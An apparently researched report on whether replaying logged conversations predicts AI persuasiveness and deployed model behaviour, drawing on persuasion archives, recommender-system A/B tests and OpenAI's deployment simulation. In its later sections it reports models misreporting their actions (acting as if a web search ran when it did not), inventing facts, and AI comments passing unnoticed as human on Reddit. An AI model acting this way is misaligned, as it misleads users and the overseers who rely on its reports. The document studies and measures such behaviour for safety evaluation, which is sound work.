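Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on 24 chatbots that sell airline tickets. Twenty people talked to each one five times, which gave 2,400 scored conversations. The researchers then used ENIGMA to estimate each chatbot's score using only conversations with the other 23. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the scores people gave, compared with 0.73 when a trained model played the customer instead. Some of the chatbots were terrible and therefore easy to identify, but among the good ones the correlation was still 0.89 for ENIGMA, against 0.37 for the simulated customer.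 On 29 chatbots built for casual conversation, with roughly 3,000 logged conversations, ENIGMA's average correlation was 0.97.

These results are much better than ordinary weighting gives for text, and the scores came from the people in the conversations. But ENIGMA did well partly because the logs contained chatbots similar to the one it was evaluating. When Jiang and colleagues removed those from the casual-conversation logs, the correlation fell to 0.65 and the rank correlation to 0.52. They also describe an earlier automatic measure whose correlation with human ratings fell from 0.37 to 0.13 when the log left out the system under test. Conversation length alone gave a correlation of 0.27.

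The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer with a new generation of models, because the test is meant to show whether the new model does something its predecessors didn't. Jiang and colleagues also avoided using conversations between two people as their log for ticket sales. Human sellers almost always complete the booking, so their conversations reveal little about how chatbots fail. r/ChangeMyView has a similar limitation, since people write most of its posts and it contains few examples of what a new model would do.

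### How much the conversation adds

A tester could avoid most of these problems by scoring only one reply, as OpenAI did, but the score would miss any persuasive power the model gains from responding to what the person says. In survey experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a conversation with a model shifted political attitudes roughly 40% to 50% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

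Some of that gain may come from the conversation's extra text and the extra time it takes, rather than from interaction. But if the figure is about right, a test of single messages would understate the effect of a full conversation by around a third, even if it measured each message's effect perfectly.

A tester could correct for that if every model gained by the same proportion, and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose model A shifts attitudes by 6 points with a single message and gains 20% from conversation, while model B shifts them by 5.5 points and gains 50%. In conversation, B shifts attitudes by 8.3 points and A by only 7.2, so a tester who measured only single replies would wrongly conclude that A is more persuasive.

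## What biases do the archives themselves carry?

Whether a reply wins a delta depends partly on who wrote it, how early it arrived and who was asking. Yet replay tests and off-policy estimates often treat a delta simply as a record of how persuasive the reply was.

### What a delta counts

The forum's success rate varies more than twentyfold with the unit of counting.

| Unit | Share that won a delta | Period |
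|---|---|---|
| Single comments | 1.1% | 2013–2015 |
| Debates (one challenger's reply and what follows it) | 3.5% | 2013–2019 |
| Posts | 23.5% | 2013–2019 |
| Posts with at least ten replies from challengers | about 30% | 2013–2015 |

The rate for comments is calculated from counts in *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026), and the rate for busy posts comes from Tan and colleagues. The other two rates come from Manzoor's 2020 talk, *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*. A model with a 5% success rate would look excellent compared with the rate for comments but poor compared with the rate for posts.

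Researchers also disagree about which comment earned a delta. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) counts every comment the delta winner had written earlier in that thread as opinion-changing, because a poster may change their mind several messages before saying so. Some of those comments probably persuaded nobody on their own. The study's crowdworkers compared opinion-changing human comments with replies from three language models, all weak by current standards. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Part of that margin may come from comparing a self-contained reply with a fragment of a longer exchange.

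People also award deltas when they concede minor points, so a ranking by logged deltas can place a system that won ten this way above one that won six for complete changes of mind.

### Who replies, and when

People choose which posts to answer, and they presumably prefer subjects they know and arguments they expect to win, so their success rates are probably higher than if they answered posts at random. A model in a benchmark doesn't have this advantage, because it has to answer whatever the tester gives it.

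The first two challengers succeed more often than the tenth, which suggests that early replies do better. Tan and colleagues found that early entry also helped people commenting on the forum for the first time, so the advantage probably doesn't come only from experienced users seeing posts sooner. In Manzoor's data, a reply about 24 places further down the queue was 0.9 percentage points less likely to succeed, a drop equal to a quarter of the average success rate.

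A chatbot can always reply within minutes, so a forecast based on the average human's position among the replies would understate its success on the forum. The Zurich experimenters did check whether speed explained their AI's advantage over people, and report in *Can AI Change Your View?* that the results held after they controlled for the delay between post and comment.

### The number beside the name

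Reddit shows each commenter's total of past deltas beside their username. People with high totals win more often, but they may also argue better. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* found that top persuaders cited more outside evidence, wrote longer comments and kept exchanges going longer than equally active users. If some of their success came from reputation, a judge trained to predict deltas from text may overrate long, well-sourced comments.

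In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate reputation from skill with an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause (here, reputation) and affects the outcome only through that cause. They used a commenter's average past position in the queue of replies. Someone who often replied after many others will have collected fewer deltas than an equally good arguer who replied early.

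Manzoor and colleagues found that ten more reputation points raised the chance of success by 31% of the platform average. Suppose two groups argue equally well, but the early arrivals have 20 points each and the late arrivals have 10. If the early group wins 4.6% of debates and the late group wins 3.5%, the ten extra points account for the difference of 1.1 percentage points, which is roughly the effect the study found.

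The calculation fails if past position affects today's result in some other way. People who used to reply early probably still do, so the researchers controlled for position in the current debate. They also controlled for the post, the text of the reply and the commenter's past success rate. But people who usually reply early may also answer a poster's follow-up questions faster, which the text wouldn't show.

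Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) avoid this worry with a randomised experiment. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, they hid the delta totals of half of the nearly 20,000 commenters in the study for about ten weeks. Hiding the totals made no difference on average, or for people with fewer than ten deltas, but it had opposite effects on the two groups with ten or more. The success rates below are derived from the effects they report.

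| Deltas before the experiment | Success rate, total shown | Success rate, total hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10–39 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 40 or more | 5.6% | 3.3% |

The top group did four times as well as the middle group when totals were visible, but only about 1.3 times as well when they were hidden. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the top group had only 229 people and the effect on them was barely statistically significant. Commenters under the same post may also have affected one another's results.

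The experiment suggests that the archive makes the arguments of famous commenters look more persuasive than they are, and those of people in the middle look less persuasive. This matters because the 229 people in the top group, about 1% of the commenters in the experiment, won 28% of the deltas. The result doesn't contradict the 31% estimate, since showing or hiding a total is a different change from adding ten points.

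### Behaviour that responds to the other person

In a conversation, the other person's mood and situation can be hidden confounders. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example of counsellors who say "you're welcome" after clients thank them. The phrase will be more common in conversations that went well, but telling counsellors to say it more often wouldn't help anyone.

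They studied Crisis Text Line, where volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, using the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. They made two corrections:

1. They measured each counsellor's habits in half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half. A cheerful client could then no longer produce both the cheerful language and the good result.
2. They compared counsellors only within the same shift, because the service assigns clients to the counsellors on duty at random.

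After both corrections, some apparent effects shrank or disappeared. Conversation length had no significant effect. Long conversations had looked effective because those that reached a proper close averaged 28.4 messages, against 20.0 for those the client abandoned, but the abandoned ones were shorter because the client left. Positive language was mostly a sign of clients who were easier to help. Writing longer messages and echoing the client's words still looked promising for improving clients' ratings.

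On r/ChangeMyView, conceding points is associated with winning more deltas. An analyst could check this link in a similar way, by comparing how often each commenter concedes in half of their threads with how often they win in the other half. But more than half of the challengers in Manzoor's data had only one debate, so their records can't be split. Nobody assigns commenters to posts either, so there is no equivalent of a shift.

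### Who posts, and what disappears

Original posters have agreed in advance that they may be wrong, so they are probably easier to persuade than people who hold the same view just as firmly but never asked for a challenge. They may still be harder to persuade than someone with no settled opinion, since they held theirs strongly enough to write 500 characters about it. Freeborn and colleagues add that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are under-represented, so a test on these posts provides little evidence about persuasion on some of the subjects that worry people most.

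Deletions also remove part of the record. Tan and colleagues left out discussions whose poster had since deleted their account. When Dönmez and Falenska cleaned the same archive, they lost about 2% of posts and 5% of comments, mostly because these were deleted, orphaned or very short. But deletion removed more than half of the posts the Zurich team had answered. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown. The archive is missing successes if posters delete out of embarrassment at losing the argument, but failures if they delete because the replies annoyed them.

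The archive contains almost no trace of people who read without commenting. The forum had about 211,000 subscribers in the period the archive covers, but the average post had only 24 participants. Whether a comment wins a delta from the poster may not reflect how well it persuades these silent readers.

### What pairing fixes

Comparing a winning and a losing reply to the same post removes some of these problems, since both replies address the same poster and the same view. For example, commenters who pick easy posts gain no advantage in this comparison.

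Paired replies can still come from very different authors. One may have 200 deltas beside their name, or have chosen the post because they work in the field. The replies also differ in timing and length. In Tan and colleagues' pairs, guessing the winner from order of arrival was right 54.3% of the time, so timing gave only a small advantage after matching. Guessing from word count was right about 60% of the time. When they cut both replies to the same length, measures of how the reply's vocabulary related to the post's did about as well as before, so length doesn't fully explain which reply won.

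Pairing also adds a selection effect. Each pair must include a winner, so every pair comes from a poster who changed their view at least once, and the roughly 70% of busy threads that ended without a delta are excluded. A model could become very good at picking winners among these pairs without learning anything about how to persuade a poster who resisted everyone.

### When the old system was learning

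Chatbot logs can have a further bias if the system adjusted its behaviour while the data were being collected. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that if a system favours whatever has worked so far, the average logged result for each option tends to be too low. Their proof assumes that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen. With more than two options, it also assumes that the results of an option the system passes over don't affect which of the others it chooses.

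Suppose a chatbot has two tactics, A and B, that each work half the time. It tries each once, then uses the better performer for its third and last conversation, choosing A if they tie.

- If A succeeds at first (probability 50%), the chatbot uses it again, and A's average result is 75%.
- If both fail (25%), it also uses A again, and A's average is 25%.
- If A fails and B succeeds (25%), it never returns to A, whose record stays at 0%.

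The expected average for A is 0.5 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.25 × 0%, or 43.75%, although its true success rate is 50%. The average is too low because later trials dilute a lucky start, but an unlucky start may never be followed by enough trials to correct it.

The bias can also make equal options look unequal. If both tactics work only 5% of the time, which is closer to the rate for deltas, the expected averages are 4.9% for A and 2.7% for B. B looks much worse only because it loses ties, and most trials end in a tie at zero. Three conversations is an extreme case. With many more, the bias in the best option's average can nearly vanish, but Nie and colleagues found in simulations that it can persist for weaker options, which the system stops trying.

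A developer can avoid the problem by choosing replies with fixed probabilities, or correct for it with inverse propensity weighting if every option always has some chance of being chosen.

### The best of ten equal models

Picking the top scorer creates an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model that are all equally persuasive, with a true score of 50. Sampling noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores will be 1.54 standard deviations above the truth:

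50 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 54.6

The lowest score will average 45.4, so the developer will typically see a spread of about nine points among ten identical models. If a score of 55 counts as dangerous, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will score that high by luck.

For safety, errors in the lowest scores matter more. A developer who releases the version with the lowest persuasion score will underestimate its persuasiveness by 4.6 points on average. This error is smaller when the true differences between versions are much larger than the noise in their scores.

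Scoring the chosen version again on new posts removes this error, because the second score doesn't depend on the luck that got it chosen. It doesn't correct for a judge's consistent preferences, which affect both scores equally.

### Old threads and new models

The standard archive covers January 2013 to August 2015, and researchers still use it in 2026. As Dönmez and Falenska point out, its age has the advantage that no language model wrote any of the comments. The forum's overall success rate doesn't seem to have changed much. It was 3.5% of debates up to 2019 and 2.7% in the human baseline for the Zurich experiment, which used a similar counting rule.

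An archive's age gives a new model an unfair advantage on some topics. If someone argued in 2014 that Britain would never vote to leave the European Union, a current model can reply that it did. A rater would find this convincing, but no commenter could have said it at the time.

The threads have also been public for a decade, so models may have trained on them. Tan and colleagues kept the last four months of discussions separate to test their methods fairly. That worked in 2016, but it doesn't protect a test of a model that may have read both parts. Training on the threads could help a model in two ways:

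- **Recalling the result.** A model asked which reply won might remember the delta. This doesn't seem to happen much, since widespread recall should have produced much better predictions than Chen, Chen and Li or Freeborn and colleagues got from their models.
- **Reusing the argument.** A model asked to write a reply might reproduce a winning point without remembering that it won. Low scores on prediction tasks don't rule this out.

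A more direct check would compare a model's scores on old threads with its scores on posts written after its training ended. The Zurich experimenters avoided the problem by answering new posts as they appeared, and they filtered out posts that required knowledge from after 2023, which their models lacked. But some of the "human" comments in recent threads may come from AI. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user suggested during the four months it covers that the experimenters' own comments were AI-written.

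## What did recommender and advertising systems find when offline scores met live tests?

Online shops, news sites and advertisers have compared offline scores with live results for more than a decade. They score a new recommender system on old logs, then run an A/B test that randomly splits users between the old system and the new one. Persuasion researchers have rarely made this comparison.

Most academics can't run live tests, so offline tests still dominate recommender research, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026). But *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that offline rankings often don't hold with real users.

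### Clicks that would have happened anyway

A common offline test hides the next item a user clicked and checks whether the new system would have recommended it. This rewards the system for predicting what people did without seeing its recommendations.

Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers. Without a recommendation, 300 of them read a front-page story and 20 read a story deep in the archive. With one, 310 read the front-page story and 100 read the archive story. An offline test would favor recommending the front-page story because it matches 300 logged clicks rather than 20, an error known as popularity bias. In a live test, recommending the front-page story would add only 10 readers, while recommending the archive story would add 80.

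People click more on items near the top of a page, partly because many never see the rest, and this creates position bias in click logs. If 80% of visitors see the top slot and 20% see the bottom one, an article at the top that appeals to one viewer in ten gets clicks from 8% of visitors, while an article at the bottom that appeals to one in five gets clicks from only 4%, so the log shows twice the click rate for the less appealing article.

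Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found a case of popularity bias on a Swiss news site. Garcin's thesis, *Aggregating Information from the Crowd* (2014), gives the details. They compared three ways of picking stories: by popularity, at random, and with a "context tree", which makes predictions from the sequence of articles a visitor has just read.

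The offline test used three weeks of logs from a period when the site had no automatic recommendations. It checked whether each visitor's next article was among the three articles a method picked. The live test that followed randomly assigned visits to the three methods and counted clicks on the recommendations for two weeks.

| Method | Offline rank | Live click rate, visits of 3–5 articles | Live click rate, visits of 6–10 articles |
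|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular stories | 1st | under 7% | under 7% |
| Context tree | 2nd | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Random stories | 3rd | 8.9% | 9.7% |

The offline winner came last, behind stories picked at random, because visitors had usually seen the popular stories on the front page already.

Garcin also scored the methods live by the offline rule, counting a hit whenever a visitor read a predicted article, whether or not they reached it through the recommendation. For the context tree and the random method, the live hit rate exceeded the offline hit rate by roughly the click rate on recommendations. So the offline score had mostly measured what people would have read anyway. Similarly, a model could do well at Freeborn and colleagues' task of forecasting deltas by recognising posters who were about to change their minds whatever anyone said.

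Live data can also be misleading without the right comparison. Visits with a click on a recommendation averaged 3.75 articles, against 1.25 for other visits, but this doesn't show that recommendations tripled the length of visits. A visit with such a click includes at least two articles by definition, and people who read more have more chances to click.

Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, tried to predict a news site's live click rate over time from offline measures. Using accuracy alone gave an error 10% larger than assuming a constant click rate. Adding measures of how varied, wide-ranging and unexpected the recommendations were cut the error to less than half that of the constant-rate assumption. The best formula differed between sites and between algorithms, and the researchers found none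 that worked everywhere.

### Different users, and users who change

An offline score can rank systems correctly for some people and wrongly for others. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2020) scored 800 recommender variants offline on 18 measures for a Czech travel agency. They then ran 12 of the variants live for a month, mostly choosing those with the best or worst offline scores.

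Among newer users, variants that predicted logged choices more accurately tended to do somewhat better in live tests. Among users who had viewed 16 or more tours, the correlation reversed. Peska and Vojtas suspect that experienced users had already seen the obvious choices and wanted something different. The correlation between a persuasion score and live results could similarly reverse if the standard argument on an issue works on people who have never heard it but bores those who have.

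Two of the variants had almost identical accuracy scores offline, but among users who had viewed one to five tours, one had the highest click rate of the twelve (1.12%) and the other had the lowest (0.56%). The researchers think the one with the lowest rate did worse because it almost never recommended tours the user had already looked at, and people may trust recommendations more when some are familiar. The twelve variants got only 928 clicks in total, so the exact rates are uncertain.

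Peska and Vojtas then built a formula to predict live results from offline scores and used it to choose new variants. In a second live test, the variants chosen for clicks had a click rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the earlier winner, a difference that chance could easily explain. Peska and Vojtas also describe a more encouraging case, a 2017 job recommendation contest in which most teams maintained their offline performance when their systems went live.

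In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) simulated users so they could control how users behaved. They ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and compared each one's offline accuracy with the ratings its recommendations later received. The two were correlated in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, better offline scores brought little improvement in ratings.

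In one environment, users grew fonder of topics they saw often. A recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings did much better there than random recommendations, although the two had nearly the same offline score. The recommender had pushed users' tastes towards a few topics, so they liked its later recommendations more. When the researchers switched this effect off, the recommender did no better than random. An offline test that treats preferences as fixed misses this kind of influence, which a persuasion test is supposed to detect.

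The positive overall result is probably too optimistic, because Krauth and colleagues sampled their offline data evenly across users and items, so it had none of the popularity or position bias of a real log. They treat a system's failure in simulation as a strong warning, but they don't take success as proof that it will work.

### Correcting for the old system's choices

None of the offline rankings above corrected for how items came to be shown to users. Gilotte and colleagues tested estimators that do, using records of 39 A/B tests of a commercial recommender at the advertising company Criteo. The records covered hundreds of billions of recommendations and included the probability with which the system chose each list of products. For each test, they used only the old system's log to estimate how much the new system would change clicks, then compared the estimate with the change measured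 live.

So many product lists were possible that the importance weights became extremely uneven. In one test, the researchers had to cap the weights at about 100 to make random error small enough to detect a 1% improvement. They would have needed a cap above 10^23 to guarantee that the bias from capping was equally small. They used the cap of 100 and compared four ways of handling the weight it removed.

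| Treatment of the removed weight | Correlation with live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Scale everything up by one factor | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Scale separately within groups with similar expected clicks | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Scale separately for each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The first method consistently underestimated new systems, since the cap falls on the choices they favour.

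Gilotte and colleagues use an invented example to show why a single scaling factor isn't enough. Registered customers are a tenth of the total, and their average value rises from 10 under the old system to 12 under the new one. Everyone else stays at 1. The true overall average therefore rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But if the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the estimate is

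(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

The improvement looks like a decline, because the estimate gives too little weight to the customers who benefited. Scaling each group separately corrects this.

Even the best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with live results, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest was noise in the live tests. Nearly half of the improvements the method predicted didn't appear live, so it is a poor way to forecast the size of an effect but a reasonable way to decide what to test next.

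Companies generally use offline scores to decide which candidates to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a funnel in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates and the few that remain go to a live test. At Criteo, a false alarm led to one unnecessary live test, while a missed improvement might never reach users. In a safety test, the equivalent miss is a dangerously persuasive model that scores low and so escapes closer examination. A 16% miss rate would be worrying in that setting, and Criteo had far better logs than persuasion researchers have.

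Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that live A/B tests can pick the wrong one of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation, even though each offline estimate is less accurate. In an A/B test, the two algorithms get different users, so their random errors are independent. Offline evaluation uses the same data for both. If the log happens to contain unusually keen users, both estimates will tend to be too high, and much of the error cancels when the analyst compares them.

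If one system is truly 2 points better than another and each live estimate has a standard error of 3 points, an A/B test picks the wrong system about 32% of the time. Offline estimates with standard errors of 5 points would pick the wrong one 19% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Persuasion testers can get the same advantage by giving every model the same posts. Using the same posts doesn't help with errors that favour one model, such as a judge's preference for that model's style.

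### Which offline score predicts which outcome

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested several offline scores at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable setting that shifts its recommendations from products people are likely to click on towards products they are likely to order after clicking. For two weeks in 2024, they tested five settings, each on a different random group of users, with about 5.3 million recommendation displays per group.

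One offline score measured how often the user's next click was among the model's top 20 products. A 1% increase in this score went with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate, but a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. A second score measured how often a click within the top 20 ended in an order. It tracked live orders per click, though much less precisely. Multiplying the two scores gave a good predictor of units sold.

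So a score can predict one outcome well and predict the wrong direction for another. A persuasion score that tracks whether people read a reply may not predict whether they change their minds.

OTTO's result is narrow despite its 26.5 million displays, because all five groups used the same model. Any offline score that rose steadily as the researchers moved the setting towards clicks would have appeared to predict clicks. The experiment doesn't show that these scores can correctly rank two models with different designs.

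### Training ad text on past clicks

The favourable case closest to persuasion comes from Meta, where Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used old logs to train a model that writes advertisements. They worked in three stages:

1. They collected about 7 million pairs of human-written ads from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image and audience. Within each pair, only the main text differed, and one version had a higher click rate.
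2. They trained a "reward model" to predict which text in a pair had done better.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train a language model to write text that the reward model rated highly. They called the result AdLlama.

The reward model resembles the judge in a replay because it scores new text that nobody has reacted to yet. But it was trained on what people did, whereas the raters and AI judges in persuasion tests usually give an opinion.

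The predictor picked the better text in only about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, close to the 58% that O'Keefe found for human ratings of persuasive messages. That was still accurate enough to train on, because being right slightly more often than chance can improve a model over millions of examples, provided the errors don't all favour the same flaw.

Meta then ran a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 American advertisers. Half had access to AdLlama, and half to a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 0.7% to 13% for that increase.

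Better wording may explain only part of the increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, and that system favours the variations that perform best. Advertisers also chose which of the AI's suggestions to use.

The experiment is good evidence that a score learned from logged reactions can improve text in the real world. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because it compared only two models and the researchers didn't report a predicted increase to compare with the 6.7%.

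They also found that when they trained too long on the reward model's scores, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. They chose a version from before the decline using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements. A developer who trained a chatbot to do well on a persuasion replay would risk the same problem, and the replay score alone wouldn't reveal it.

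### How far the comparison with persuasion goes

| | Criteo's recommendations | Meta's ad text | Replays on r/ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system produces | A list of existing products | New text | New text |
| Probabilities of the logged choices | Recorded | Not needed for its method | Unknown |
| Outcome of interest | Clicks | Clicks, as a stand-in for purchases | A changed mind |
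| Basis of the offline score | Real clicks, reweighted | A model trained on real clicks | Usually raters or an AI judge |

A fixed list of options makes reweighting possible, but even a fairly short list can leave little usable data. When Maksai and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' matching method at swissinfo.ch, with about 200 candidate stories, they could keep only 266 of 55,587 logged events. The method worked fairly well for the first recommendation on the page, but its predictions for the third had little correlation with the real click rates. This was because clicks on the third story depended on the first two, a kind of dependence that is even stronger between turns in a conversation.

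Persuasion is also harder to measure than clicks. A website records every user's clicks immediately and at almost no cost. People who change their minds may not notice, may not say so, or may change back a week later. Researchers usually have to ask, and most users won't answer. A persuasion developer will therefore never have anything like Criteo's hundreds of billions of observations.

Persuasion testers may have an easier job in one respect. Criteo was looking for differences of around 1% between versions of a mature system, while language models a few generations apart can differ by much more. A replay could therefore rank a very weak model against a very strong one more reliably than Criteo's correlation of 0.49 suggests.

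On the whole, the failures carry over to persuasion more readily than the successes. Popular stories won offline at swissinfo.ch because the test didn't measure what readers would have done without the recommendation, and a replay doesn't measure what posters would have done without the message. The successes depended on things that persuasion replays mostly lack: recorded probabilities at Criteo, close variants of a single model at OTTO, and millions of comparisons based on real behaviour at Meta. Meta's approach looks the easiest to adapt, because it works on new text and doesn't need recorded probabilities. It would still need a large set of messages that differed only in their wording, with a record of how much each one changed people's minds.

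## Does replaying real chats predict how a deployed model behaves?

Replay predicts some kinds of behaviour fairly well. In 2026 OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with later models, estimated how often each model would misbehave, and compared the estimates with the models' behaviour after release. Recommender companies routinely make this kind of comparison for their own systems. OpenAI's work was mostly retrospective, and it predicted only what the models would write, whereas persuasion also depends on how people respond.

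### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
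4. An AI grader, with fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the replay stops after one reply, no logged user ever appears to answer a message they didn't see.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and chats with attached files. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

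### What it predicted well

The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

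Three of the challenging prompts' six misses are on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change. Without extremism, the replay is right in 9 out of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. If smaller changes count too, the replay is right in 20 out of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The replay's forecast rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100.

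The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew GPT-5.2's approximate rates could have predicted a large gap. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay's predictions and 0.87 for predictions that assume GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

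### Where it failed

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The replay forecasts did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was slightly worse.

The replay was closer to the real rate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that the large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't trust the replay only for those.

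The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer guess. Even without this category, the replay's average score would have been slightly worse than that of using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

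Replay worked better for detecting that the behaviour existed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They registered a second set after the release, on 20 April, having made the replay more realistic but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The first set didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The second set beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the evidence weakened (p = 0.047) when the researchers fixed a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. Because they found the mistake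 after seeing the results, they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

Accurate forecasts also don't show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate. If it flags twice as many replies as it should, both numbers double and the forecast looks just as accurate.

### Was it the replay or the conversations?

A forecast can go wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. With the same model and the same conversations, a perfect replay would give the real rate, so any gap comes from the replay itself. The total error is then a product:

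forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old chats ÷ replay on own chats) × (replay on own chats ÷ real rate)

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay on the model's own chats gives 10, and the replay on old chats gives 8. The replay conditions lower the estimate by a factor of 4 and the changed conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast from old chats is a fifth of the real rate. If the old chats had given 20 instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been half the real rate.

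For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce because their results change over time. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the code as it stood at the time, the original session, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.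 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, still includes deployment simulation among the company's methods.

Changes in the conversations caused encouragingly little of the error, but the four models were closely related and released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, typically by more than they differed between successive models, so the researchers now think the most recent chats may be the best ones to replay.

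### Do old public chats work too?

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models each rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with real rates for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

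For the three newest models, the WildChat forecasts were off by roughly threefold or less on average. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the chats were two or three years out of date and about two-thirds of them had no more than two user messages. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts based on recent private logs were more accurate, with an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat.

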